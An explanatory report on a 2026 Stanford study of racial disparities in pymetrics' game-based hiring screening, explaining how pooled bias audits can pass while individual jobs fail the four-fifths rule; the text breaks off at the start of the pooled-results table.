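# AI hiring tools that pass bias audits and still disadvantage applicants by race and role: the 2026 Stanford study

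## How AI screening works and what a bias audit measures

Many employers use software to decide which job applications a recruiter will read. In May 2026, researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities published a study of about 4 million applications that one vendor of such software, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. The vendor's recommendations pass the usual American test for racial bias when all the jobs are combined. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) found that about one in ten of the jobs the researchers could test individually fails it for Black applicants, and about one in twenty fails it for Asian applicants. The combined recommendations can pass even when some jobs fail because the combined result is an average over hundreds of jobs.

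The practical worry is that employers rely on the average. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, an article for a personnel managers' trade magazine, Dunham (2026) wrote that most companies that use AI screening have asked the vendor whether anyone audited the tool, received a report that it passed, and moved on. The value of such a report depends on what the tool does and what the auditor calculated.

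### Between the application and the interview

Screening happens after a person applies and before a recruiter chooses whom to interview. The employer's system passes the application to a screening tool, or sends the applicant to the vendor's website to take a test. The tool computes a score and turns it into a rank or a label, such as "recommend" or "do not recommend". The recruiter then usually chooses from the top of the list.

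Recruiters formally make the final decision, but Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection. Each position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, and they argue that no staff could read them all. This assumption is fair for large employers but weaker for small ones. In earlier research cited in the study, which looked at hiring with fewer applicants, people in the bottom half of a ranking could still make the shortlist 18 to 31 percent of the time.

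The tools differ mainly in what they take in. The most familiar kind screens résumés. The simplest versions apply fixed rules, such as requiring a degree or no long gap in employment, and more elaborate ones rank applicants by how well their résumés match the job description. Video tools score an applicant's recorded answers to set questions. HireVue, a vendor best known for video interviews, said in May 2023 that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms. Game-based tools, for which pymetrics is the main example in this report, have applicants play short online games and use the results to infer traits such as willingness to take risks or processing speed. The newest tools give the résumé to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and have it grade the applicant. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the research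 team's plain-language summary, reports that vendors are now building screening tools on language models and on agents that carry out several steps by themselves.

A name, a school or a softball team on a résumé can hint at race or sex, while a record of how someone played a game has no such obvious hints. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author of the study, said in Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* that it was surprising to find the gaps in a game-based system.

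Employers buy these tools primarily to handle the volume of applications. Google received more than 3 million applications for about 20,000 roles in 2024, and companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level positions as in 2022, partly because applicants use AI tools to apply. Employers also want fairer hiring. Decades of research have found racial bias in human hiring decisions, and vendors often promise that software will reduce it. That promise is one reason an employer may ask for an audit and, if the result is good, consider the matter settled.

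### What "90 percent of employers" counts

The widely repeated figure that some 90 percent of employers use AI hiring tools covers automated systems more broadly, not only AI. Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90 percent of US employers rely on "hiring algorithms" to screen or rank applicants, citing *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 survey-based report from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. According to ITPro's *Automated hiring systems are rejecting qualified candidates*, 90 percent of the employers surveyed for that report used automated systems for the initial filtering or ranking of candidates (94 percent for middle-skills jobs, 92 percent for high-skills ones).

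An automated system doesn't have to use machine learning. A rule that rejects everyone with a gap in full-time employment is enough to count. According to TechRadar's *Automated job hiring software could have rejected millions of candidates*, the report was about applicant tracking systems and recruiting management systems, the ordinary software that personnel departments use to store, sort and filter applications. When the report came out, the World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are 'hiding' candidates from recruiters* (2021) described the technology as "automatic, sometimes AI-driven".

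Later accounts omit the "sometimes". Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, an interview piece from another Stanford laboratory, credits the estimate to the World Economic Forum and still refers to "automated systems". Stanford HAI's summary changes it to 90 percent of employers using "AI screening tools", and the university's news story to 90 percent using AI "to some extent". MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site covering the same Harvard report, gives different figures, 75 percent of US employers and 99 percent of the Fortune 500. It is safe to say that about nine in ten employers in a survey published in 2021 used some kind of software to make the first cut. The survey does not show how many now use a language model or a trained model like those of pymetrics.

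### The arithmetic for one job

The usual test for bias begins with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom a screening tool recommends or passes. Suppose 200 white people and 100 Black people apply for a job as a financial analyst, and the tool recommends 120 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 60 percent and 40 percent.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Here it is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny, so this tool fails for this job. The most-selected group may not be the white applicants.

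A low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply. If the tool had recommended 12 of 20 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.67, but recommending two more Black applicants would have closed the gap. A test of statistical significance compares the gap in selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce between groups of that size if the tool favoured neither. In the larger example, the gap is 20 percentage points and the typical chance gap is about 6, so the observed gap is 3.3 times as large. In the smaller one, the typical chance gap is about 19 points, so the observed gap is barely larger. The conventional threshold for significance is 1.96 times the typical chance gap, which chance alone would reach, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

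A significance test can't replace the impact ratio, because with enough applicants even a small gap is statistically significant. If a tool recommended 60 percent of 20,000 white applicants and 57 percent of 10,000 Black applicants, the gap would be about five times what chance typically produces, but the impact ratio would be 0.95, well above 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

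Now add a second job for which the same vendor screens, and at which its tool recommends both groups equally often.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse worker | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 360 of 600 (60%) | 160 of 300 (53%) | 0.89 |

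A pooled analysis merges applicants to many positions before comparing groups. It puts this vendor at 0.89, which is above the threshold. The arithmetic is correct, but Black applicants for the analyst job are as badly off as before. Including the warehouse applicants makes the overall gap small enough for the vendor to pass.

### Intent, impact and the 1978 Guidelines

This arithmetic does not measure intent, which US law uses to distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Examples include throwing out applications from Black candidates and designing a test to exclude them. Disparate impact does not require intent. It occurs when an employer gives everyone the same neutral-looking test, the test disproportionately excludes one group, and the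 employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on workplace discrimination, covers both. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, applied the theory of disparate impact to hiring software in 2023 in *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*.

Disparate impact theory goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a standardized intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately disqualified Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair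 in form, but discriminatory in operation". The theory matters for algorithms because a model can produce a large gap between groups that nobody at the vendor or the employer wanted or knew about.

The four-fifths rule came seven years later, in August 1978, when the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice issued common standards for hiring tests. The standards appeared in the Federal Register as the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.67 therefore gives an agency a reason to investigate and a plaintiff evidence to use in court. It does not establish that the employer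 broke the law, since the employer may still show that the test is related to the job. Nor does a ratio of 0.89 prove that the test is fair.

The Guidelines apply to individual jobs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the drafters had a single employer's hiring in mind, and argue that combining every position a vendor serves is an improper, or at least incomplete, use of the standard. The Guidelines also treat a screening test as one component of a longer selection process. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies may ask an employer to evaluate a component separately in unusual circumstances. An impact ratio for a screening tool describes only that component, and recruiters and interviewers may later narrow or widen the gap.

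The federal government is now retreating from the rule. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced that its lawyers had found the Guidelines unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the Guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer intended, and so push employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. The opinion does not change the text of Title VII or end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued one when the National Law Review described the plan. Rescission would change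 how agencies respond to a low impact ratio, but the ratio would still describe whom a tool recommended.

### Three things called a bias audit

People use "bias audit" for at least three different exercises, and a tool can pass one and fail another.

One kind of audit inspects the tool before or apart from its use. The auditor reads the code, looks at how the vendor trains its models, and checks whether a model meets the four-fifths rule on test data. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models this way and found that the training process constrained each of them to avoid adverse impact. An inspection can catch a fault before it harms anyone. But the people who later apply for a job may differ from the people in the test data, and an auditor who sees only the model cannot know how it will affect them.

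An auditor can also measure real outcomes by taking the applications a tool has already judged and calculating selection rates and impact ratios, as in the table above. The Stanford team did this, as pymetrics had before them, and New York City requires a version of it by law. The method shows what happened to actual applicants, but it requires data on their race, which only about 40 percent of applicants in the pymetrics data had reported. The auditor must also choose which data to pool, and the results don't show why a ratio is low. The cause may be a badly built model, a real difference in the skills the job needs, or something else about who applied.

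The remaining exercise is an experiment, which social scientists call a correspondence study when they run it on employers. Researchers write fictitious applications that are alike in everything relevant to the job, vary the name or some other sign of race or sex, and count the replies. In the largest such study of US employers, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Because the researchers assign the names, a consistent difference in replies is evidence that the name caused it, which an outcome calculation cannot provide. But the researchers see only the employer's answer and cannot tell whether a person or a program produced it. They can avoid this problem by giving altered résumés directly to a language model, but that tests the model outside any real employer's hiring process.

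Swapping names also works poorly for testing games, because changing the name on an application doesn't change how the applicant plays. A tool that never receives the applicant's name would pass a name-swapping experiment, but it could still recommend Black applicants for the analyst job at two-thirds the rate of white applicants.

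## The pymetrics screening tool and the two checks it passed

pymetrics screens applicants with games, and its policy was to test every model for racial bias before an employer could use it. Two checks supported its claims. In 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University inspected the code and confirmed that the bias test worked as the company had described. Researchers at pymetrics also analysed the results of about 400,000 real candidates and reported average impact ratios well above 0.8. The Northeastern team looked at individual models before use, and the company averaged the results of 60 models in use. The failures that later turned up at particular jobs therefore need a separate explanation for each check.

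Both checks describe the product as it was before Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics in August 2022. The period that Bommasani and colleagues studied ended four months after the sale.

### From games to a recommendation

To build a new model, a pymetrics job analyst asks the employer what the role involves and how it measures performance in that role. The employer then picks its best performers in the role, usually 50 to 100 people, to play the games. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, call these employees the "in group". Choosing them is the main way an employer influences its model.

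Pymetrics adapted its 12 core games from published psychology experiments. Around 2020 it added four games of numerical and logical reasoning, so applicants in the Stanford data played either 12 or 16. The games have no winners or losers, and the software records how a person plays and turns the record into numbers called features. One game, which uses balloons to measure risk tolerance, produces 13 features. The code that the Northeastern team inspected used 64 features in all.

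The software then removes players who skipped more than two games from the data. For players with less missing data, it fills the gaps with the median, the middle value among all players. It also trims extreme values and puts the features on a common scale.

To build the model, pymetrics compares the employees with an "out group" from its database of past players, which held more than 2 million people at the time of the 2021 paper. It tries to make this group resemble the people likely to apply. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. If each player is a point on a chart with one axis for every feature, the employees cluster somewhat more in one region than the out group does, and the classifier draws its boundary around that region. An applicant whose point falls well inside the boundary gets a high score.

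The scores only partly separate the in group from the comparison players. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the auditors' final report to the company, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, gives figures for one model that an employer had used. That model would score a randomly chosen employee from the in group above a randomly chosen comparison player about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure measures only resemblance to the employer's current high performers and does not show that applicants who play like them go on to do the job well.

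The company first looks at race at this stage. It assembles a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and sex, with equal shares from each group in the EEOC's categories. A data scientist runs the model on these players and compares how many in each group would pass with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles. The lowest impact ratio must exceed 0.8 at both cut-offs, for race and for sex. The software searches for a combination of features that separates employees from comparison players well and keeps the gaps between groups small. If it finds none, the company does not release a model, and the job analyst may go back to the employer to reconsider who counts as a high performer.

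Pymetrics calls this combination of a search and a pass mark debiasing. The procedure discards versions of the model that produce large gaps in the bias group and keeps one that does not. It does not adjust anyone's score for race. If several versions perform equally well, company policy is to choose the one with the smallest gap. But the pass mark is 0.8, so a model can go into use at 0.81.

Applicants then play the same games, and the model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Employers typically see three labels: "not recommended" below the 50th percentile, "recommended" up to the 70th, and "highly recommended" above it. They can ask for other cut-offs, and some prefer five bands. Bommasani and colleagues followed the company's advice and merged the top two labels, counting a score above 0.5 as "recommend" and anything lower as "do not recommend". On average, 58.2 percent of the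 applicants for a position scored above 0.5.

### How a model can sort by race without seeing it

The process uses race only in the bias test. The Northeastern auditors confirmed that the in-group and out-group data contained no racial labels and no obvious substitutes such as zip codes. But a feature can still carry information about race. If two racial groups tend to play differently, a model that rewards one way of playing will favour the group that plays that way more often.

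In an invented example, a bank's best analysts inflate the balloons further than most people do, so the bank's model recommends 70 percent of bold players and 40 percent of cautious ones. If 80 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants play boldly, the model will recommend 64 percent of white applicants and 49 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.77. The model fails the four-fifths rule even though it gives the same score to any two people who play alike.

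Applicants' circumstances can affect how they play the games. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Smith that a friend had remarked that avoiding risk means something different to a person at the poverty line than to a person who has always had enough to eat. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but she added that the study contains no causal evidence. She also suspects the training data, because the employees a firm chooses as examples of success probably come from a workforce that is not very diverse. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on those employees' race.

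The auditors did find that groups play differently. They compared the features of 10,786 players in one bias group. Depending on the statistical test, between 30 and 47 percent of the features differed significantly between men and women. Between 18 and 33 percent of pairwise comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference. With so many players, even small differences can be statistically significant, so these figures don't show how large the differences are.

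Game data reduce the problem of proxies for race less than pymetrics's marketing suggested. The company's white paper, *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, warns employers that innocent-looking facts, such as the quality of an applicant's high school, can stand in for race, and recommends behavioural data as a fairer starting point. Those data leave out the school but may still reflect the circumstances in which the applicant grew up.

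The effect can also vary from job to job. Every model has its own in group, so a habit that raises an applicant's score for a sales job may lower it for an accounting job. Two groups that play the same games differently may get similar results at one employer and very different results at another.

### The Northeastern audit of 2020

Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020, and the auditors did the work that summer. pymetrics paid in full, through a grant to the university, before the auditors delivered their findings. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly, but it could not stop them from publishing. Christo Wilson, who led the team, signed an agreement not to work for a competitor. The team posted these documents and the budget on *Algorithm Audits*, a web page about its work with willing companies.

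Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, but according to a note in the paper, they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote the final report. At the company's request, they left the section on model training out of the public version. These arrangements are some reason for caution, but the auditors disclosed them, and the agreed scope of the work limits the findings more than the payment does.

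The auditors set out to answer five questions:

1. Does the code correctly apply the four-fifths rule to the five racial and ethnic groups and the two sexes that it is supposed to cover?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could an employer get a biased model past the test by supplying faulty or manipulated data?
4. Do the company's procedures guard against mistakes and misconduct by its own staff?
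5. Does the way the company prepares its data make the bias test misleading?

pymetrics gave them eight notebooks, files that hold computer code alongside its results. One was a blank template. The other seven recorded finished projects for employers. The company had drawn five of these at random from the previous six months. It included another because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The last came with the data used to build and test the model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run. Afterwards they watched one of its data scientists build, test and release a model, to make sure that the code they had read was the code in use.

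The company did well on the first two questions. The code calculated the impact ratios correctly for all seven groups, and no model took race or sex as an input.

For the third question, the auditors assumed that a dishonest employer could change the in group however it liked. It might send in only white men, for instance, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 people. The auditors made up their own in groups, some overloaded with white male players, and ran them through the code. Every path through the code led to the bias test, and the attack failed. In some cases the search found no acceptable model and stopped. In others it found a model that passed the test despite the skewed data.

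This result bears on Bana's suspicion about workforces that lack diversity. A skewed in group may well bias a model, but the bias test should detect this as long as the people in the bias group play the games like future applicants.

The company relied on manual checks to guard against errors or misconduct by its own staff. The software allowed a data scientist to upload a model without running the bias test, and the system that hosted the finished models did not repeat the test. Instead, the data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copying in the pass rates by hand, and a second data scientist had to review it. The auditors judged this a reasonable protection against carelessness and noted that deliberate abuse would now take two people.

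The auditors also examined how the software handled missing values. Black players tended to have more gaps in their data, so the software filled in more of their features with the median, which may not reflect how they would have played. The auditors tried six other ways of filling the gaps in the bias group and recalculated the impact ratios. The company's model still passed, up to a cut-off at the 80th percentile. The auditors concluded that the company's method of filling gaps made no practical difference to the test.

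The auditors were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to the limits they had listed. Several of those limits came from their agreement with the company, in which they promised not to question its choice of the four-fifths rule or of the impact ratio as the measure. They did not examine combined groups, such as Black women. pymetrics had expressed interest in doing so, but regulators do not require it, and the company might face a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to satisfy a standard the regulations do not contain.

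The auditors also did not assess validity, because as computer scientists they did not feel qualified to judge it. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and they urged the company to publish the results. They made no claims about models customised for particular clients. They also did not audit the company's yearly re-testing of models on actual applicants, which is the exclusion that matters most for what came later.

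### The people in the test and the people who applied

Averaging over jobs cannot explain why the audit gave no warning, because each bias test in the notebooks covered a single model. Under pymetrics's written procedure, staff were to split the data by position and location, then calculate the impact ratios for every combination and test them for statistical significance. The procedure already required the job-by-job approach that the Stanford team later recommended.

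A likelier explanation is that the people who later applied for the jobs differed from the people in the bias group, though this is an inference that neither the auditors nor the Stanford team tested directly. Such a difference can skew the comparison if the Black or white players in the bias group are not typical of the applicants of the same race. Including equal numbers of Black and white players makes the comparison more precise without skewing it, because each race's selection rate is calculated separately.

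In the hypothetical bank example, the model recommends 70 percent of bold players and 40 percent of cautious ones, regardless of who they are. Suppose that boldness is more evenly spread in the bias group than among the bank's applicants.

| | White players who play boldly | White players recommended | Black players who play boldly | Black players recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
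| Bias group | 50% | 55% | 40% | 52% | 0.95 |
| Actual applicants | 80% | 64% | 30% | 49% | 0.77 |

Both rows show the same model. It passes the test comfortably but fails in use, and an auditor who reads every line of the code will find no mistake.

Such a shift was possible with the real bias groups. pymetrics drew them from a pool of more than 600,000 past players and matched them to the job by language and type of device, but only occasionally by region. The players came from 191 countries, with about 40 percent from the United States. A test of a model for financial analysts in Chicago could therefore include people who had applied for customer-service jobs in Johannesburg. There is no strong reason to expect racial differences in how people play the games to be the same in both sets of applicants.

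Wilson and colleagues named two sources of this danger. The bias group included only people who had applied to the company's past clients and had chosen to answer a survey about their race and sex. To address the concern about the survey, pymetrics showed them an internal study of four clients that had shared their own demographic records. It covered about 40,000 people, of whom about 5,600 appeared in both sets of records. People were more willing to state their race to pymetrics than to the employer, and the pattern held across demographic groups. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring. To address the concern about past clients, the company showed that it had built models for jobs in 16 of the 23 major groups in the US government's classification of occupations, but in only 35 of the 98 minor groups. The auditors accepted that the pool was fairly diverse, but wrote that it was not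 guaranteed to be diverse enough for every job.

The average pass rate in the Stanford data may also reflect a difference between the two populations. If the 50th percentile were the midpoint of the applicants' own scores, half of them would have passed, but 58.2 percent did. The company presumably set the percentile using other players' scores, in which case applicants scored higher than those players. This does not show that the racial gaps also differed.

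The way pymetrics searched for a model may have made matters slightly worse. It used the same bias group to guide the search and to test the model it chose. When a company picks the best of many versions using a single sample, part of that version's good result is usually luck. With roughly 2,000 players from each racial group, the effect should be small, but even a small drop could put a model that had passed at 0.81 below the passing threshold.

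pymetrics did not claim that the first test was enough. Its white paper acknowledges that the make-up of the applicant pool can strongly affect the results, and describes frequent checks on real applicants. If a model failed such a check, the company told the auditors, it would withdraw the model and train another on the new data. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable remedy, and for that reason thought their worries about the bias group valid only up to a point. But they had not audited the remedy. A later check also does nothing for the people whom a model has already turned away. The Stanford data include their applications, whether or not the company went on to replace the model.

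Even if the audit had covered real outcomes, its sample of seven models would have been small. If models fail for Black applicants about as often as positions do in the Stanford data, a random sample of seven would include no failing models nearly half the time.

### The company's analysis of 400,000 candidates

The second check used real applicants. Researchers at pymetrics tested 60 models that the company had built for 26 North American employers over 18 months in 2019 and 2020. The models had screened an average of about 7,000 candidates each. The researchers counted everyone above the 50th percentile as recommended. They took race and sex from the voluntary survey, which 85 percent of candidates had answered on average. That is about twice the share who reported their race in the Stanford data. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask, and some in the larger Stanford sample may have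 refused, which probably explains part of the difference.

Following federal guidance, the researchers excluded a group from a model's analysis if the group made up less than 2 percent of the candidates. They reported these results for the remaining groups.

| Comparison | Models | Candidates | Average impact ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 52 | 392,448 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
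| Hispanic to white | 56 | 404,952 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Women to men | 60 | 412,219 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Candidates who asked for games adapted for colour blindness, dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder did at least as well as those who did not, with average ratios between 1.00 and 1.06.

Averaging affects the company's figures but not the Northeastern audit in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues describe the figures as aggregates that ignore which position or employer an application was for. More exactly, the company's researchers calculated a ratio for each model and then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to models with more minority candidates. They also broke the averages down by broad family of jobs. The pooled analysis in the previous section merges the applicants first, but both methods hide differences between models. An average of 0.93 can include models at 1.05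 and models at 0.75.

The standard deviation, which measures how far the ratios typically lie from their average, suggests that some of them were low. If the Black-to-white ratios followed a bell curve around 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.10, about one in ten would fall below 0.8, or about five of the 52 models. This estimate is rough, because the real distribution may be lopsided and some of the low ratios may be due to chance. Still, one in ten is close to the share of positions that fail for Black applicants in the Stanford data. The company's own results may already have contained evidence of the problem, though few readers would have looked closely at the standard deviations.

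Two choices made the results look better than they might have if the researchers had fully applied the four-fifths rule. They compared Black and Hispanic candidates with white candidates, but the rule compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. They also reported no overall comparison for Asian candidates, for whom the Stanford team later found adverse impact in about one in twenty positions.

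Accounts of the Stanford study tend to merge the company's analysis with the Northeastern audit. Bana told Smith that the vendor had published "aggregated audits" that showed no measurable bias, and that averaging was the main reason earlier research had missed what her team found. She added that the earlier work covered far fewer positions. Both points fit the company's analysis, but they don't explain the Northeastern result, which involved no averaging over jobs and no real applicants. The difference affects what employers can do. An employer worried about averaging can ask the vendor for the figures on its own job, but one worried about the bias group has to wait until enough people have applied and then test the model on them.

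### The comparison with older tests

The company's researchers spent most of their article on what employers would use instead of hiring algorithms. They argued that a machine-learning model should be compared with a standardised test that psychologists built by hand, because large employers have used standardised tests for nearly a century. Critics of these algorithms, they said, often write as if the alternative were a recruiter's unaided judgment.

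The researchers' case begins with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which left employers with two ways to defend their tests. They could look for tests with smaller racial gaps, or show that their existing tests were related to the job. The researchers say industrial psychologists soon gave up on the first and concentrated on the second. The profession came to speak of a "diversity–validity dilemma", meaning that a test with smaller gaps must be worse at picking good workers. The researchers replied that the dilemma arose partly because test developers aimed only at predicting performance and looked at the gaps afterwards. A computer can produce hundreds of versions of a test and keep one that is acceptable on both performance prediction and racial gaps, as the pymetrics search does.

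Older hiring tests show large racial gaps. On tests of cognitive ability, Black test-takers score about one standard deviation lower on average than white test-takers. If an employer sets the pass mark so that half the white candidates pass, about 16 percent of the Black candidates will, an impact ratio of 0.32 (16 divided by 50). Work samples, in which candidates carry out part of the job, show about half that gap in scores and a ratio of 0.60. The company's white paper uses 0.32 for cognitive tests and 0.74 for recruiters' review of résumés. The 0.74 appears to come from research cited in the paper, which found that white applicants received 36 percent more callbacks than Black applicants (100 divided by 136 is 0.74).

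This argument is strong for an employer that would otherwise use a cognitive test. Even a pymetrics model with a ratio of 0.75 would recommend Black applicants at more than twice the relative rate of a test with a ratio of 0.32. The argument is weaker for an employer that would otherwise have recruiters read résumés, because the ratio for that method, 0.74, is about what a failing pymetrics model might have. The figures also come from different groups of people, as the researchers acknowledged. They suggested that future studies give the same candidates both kinds of test.

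A high impact ratio is also easy to achieve if accuracy does not matter, since choosing applicants at random would give a ratio of about 1.00. The comparison with older tests therefore depends on whether the games identify good workers, and the company's evidence for that was weak. The researchers trained each model on 80 percent of the in group, the employer's high performers, and tested whether it recognised the remaining 20 percent. This shows that high performers have something in common in how they play, but not that applicants who share it will perform well once hired. The researchers called for studies that would follow candidates into the job.

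## The Stanford study's job-by-job results by race and role

The Northeastern audit covered seven pymetrics models, and the company's own analysis covered 60. Bommasani and colleagues had a much larger dataset of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. This was enough to calculate an impact ratio for each job separately and count how often jobs failed.

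### Who is in the data

For each application, the researchers received an anonymous applicant number, the score from the pymetrics model, an occupational code for the job if the company had one, and the applicant's answers to the survey on race and sex. They did not receive names, and they did not try to guess the race of people who had left the question blank. About 62 percent of applicants did not identify themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, the four groups in the analysis, so the results by race describe only the other 38 percent.

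The jobs ranged from entry level to director, and the employers were mostly large. About half had annual revenue above $5 billion, and professional services and finance were the most common industries. North America accounted for 55 percent of the client accounts, Europe, the Middle East and Africa for 25 percent, and the Asia-Pacific region for 17 percent. London was the most common city among applicants.

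This international spread probably explains why Asian applicants are the largest of the four groups. The study's figures imply that they sent about 780,000 applications, compared with about 640,000 from white applicants, 155,000 from Black applicants and 133,000 from Hispanic applicants. The same percentage therefore represents about five times as many applications for Asian applicants as for Black applicants.

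The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, about one for every three positions. A single model with a large racial gap can therefore account for several failing positions.

### An agreement without a veto

pymetrics gave the researchers this data voluntarily. Bana told Smith that the team had wanted to know whether hiring algorithms give the same people the same answer everywhere, and that the company "generously shared" its records. The written agreement, which the researchers printed at the end of their paper, also mentioned comparisons between demographic groups. pymetrics knew from the start that the team would look at race.

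The agreement did not let pymetrics block publication. The company had 30 days to read a draft and require the researchers to remove confidential company information, but it could not require any other changes. It could ask for up to 30 more days if the draft contained something it might patent. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problem at once and have the paper record what it had done.

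The agreement also barred the researchers from sharing the data with anyone else and required them to delete it within 24 hours of the end of the term on December 31, 2025. They have published their code, so outsiders can check the method, but nobody can rerun the analysis on the same records without a new agreement with the company. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*.

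Outside researchers almost never get records like these. Bommasani explained to Smith that a researcher who suspects a search engine of favouring a brand can type in searches and check the results. Hiring tools, however, work inside companies, and an outsider usually cannot try one without buying it. Their effects are also hard to isolate in general employment statistics. Most studies therefore rely on data from public job sites such as Indeed and LinkedIn. Bana said that the earlier papers she had seen on real hiring tools covered a single firm, or one to three positions.

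Bommasani and colleagues propose that lawmakers consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data. Their model is the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to share data with researchers. Like hiring vendors, social media companies had been reluctant to share data before the law required it. The researchers don't specify what a similar law for hiring would contain, but they argue that hiring decisions matter a great deal to applicants, that employers use these tools very widely, and that no other source of data would be adequate.

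They also worry that their paper will make vendors less likely to share data voluntarily. pymetrics published research on its models, paid for an outside inspection of its code and handed over four years of results. It then drew headlines about racial bias, while vendors that had shared nothing did not. Another vendor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that refusing is safer. This is the best argument for a legal requirement, because a voluntary system penalises the companies that take part.

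### The test at each position

To count as adverse impact, a gap had to give an impact ratio below 0.8 and also be too large to put down to chance. The researchers compared it with the typical chance gap by calculating a statistic called z:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most-selected group, and s₂ is the rate of the group that may be at a disadvantage. The sizes of the two groups are n₁ and n₂, and p is their combined selection rate. The threshold is the conventional 1.96.

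Suppose 1,000 white and 200 Black people apply for a finance job, and the tool recommends 600 of the white applicants and 80 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 60 and 40 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.67. The tool recommends 680 of the 1,200 applicants, so p is 0.567 and the denominator of z is 0.038. Dividing the gap of 0.20 by 0.038 gives a z of about 5.2, and the job fails both conditions.

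The same gap can go undetected in a job with few applicants. The researchers followed EEOC guidance and tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. At that minimum, if 15 applicants are white and 15 are Black, and the tool recommends about half of them overall, the selection rates must differ by about 36 percentage points for z to reach 1.96.

Testing hundreds of positions also risks false alarms. If the tool treated two groups identically everywhere, about one comparison in twenty would still reach 1.96 by chance. Across the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, that would be about 39 false alarms, although some would have ratios above 0.8 and would not count.

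The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a standard method for large batches of tests. It ranks the positions by how likely chance alone would be to produce their gaps, from least to most likely, and sets a limit on that probability for each rank. With 772 positions, the limit is 0.0065 percent for the first and 0.65 percent, or a z of about 2.7, for the hundredth. The method finds the last position on the list that meets its limit, then accepts that position and all those ranked ahead of it. On average, no more than 5 percent of the accepted gaps should be due to chance.

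This correction makes the study's counts conservative. An agency investigating one employer over one job would not need to correct for 772 tests, and the researchers note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement. It is less clear whether federal agencies will keep investigating such gaps. Since the Justice Department's opinion in June, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the 1978 Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

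### The pooled result passes

The researchers began with a pooled analysis of all the applications.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to the white rate | Average of the ratios at individual positions |
|---|---|---|---|
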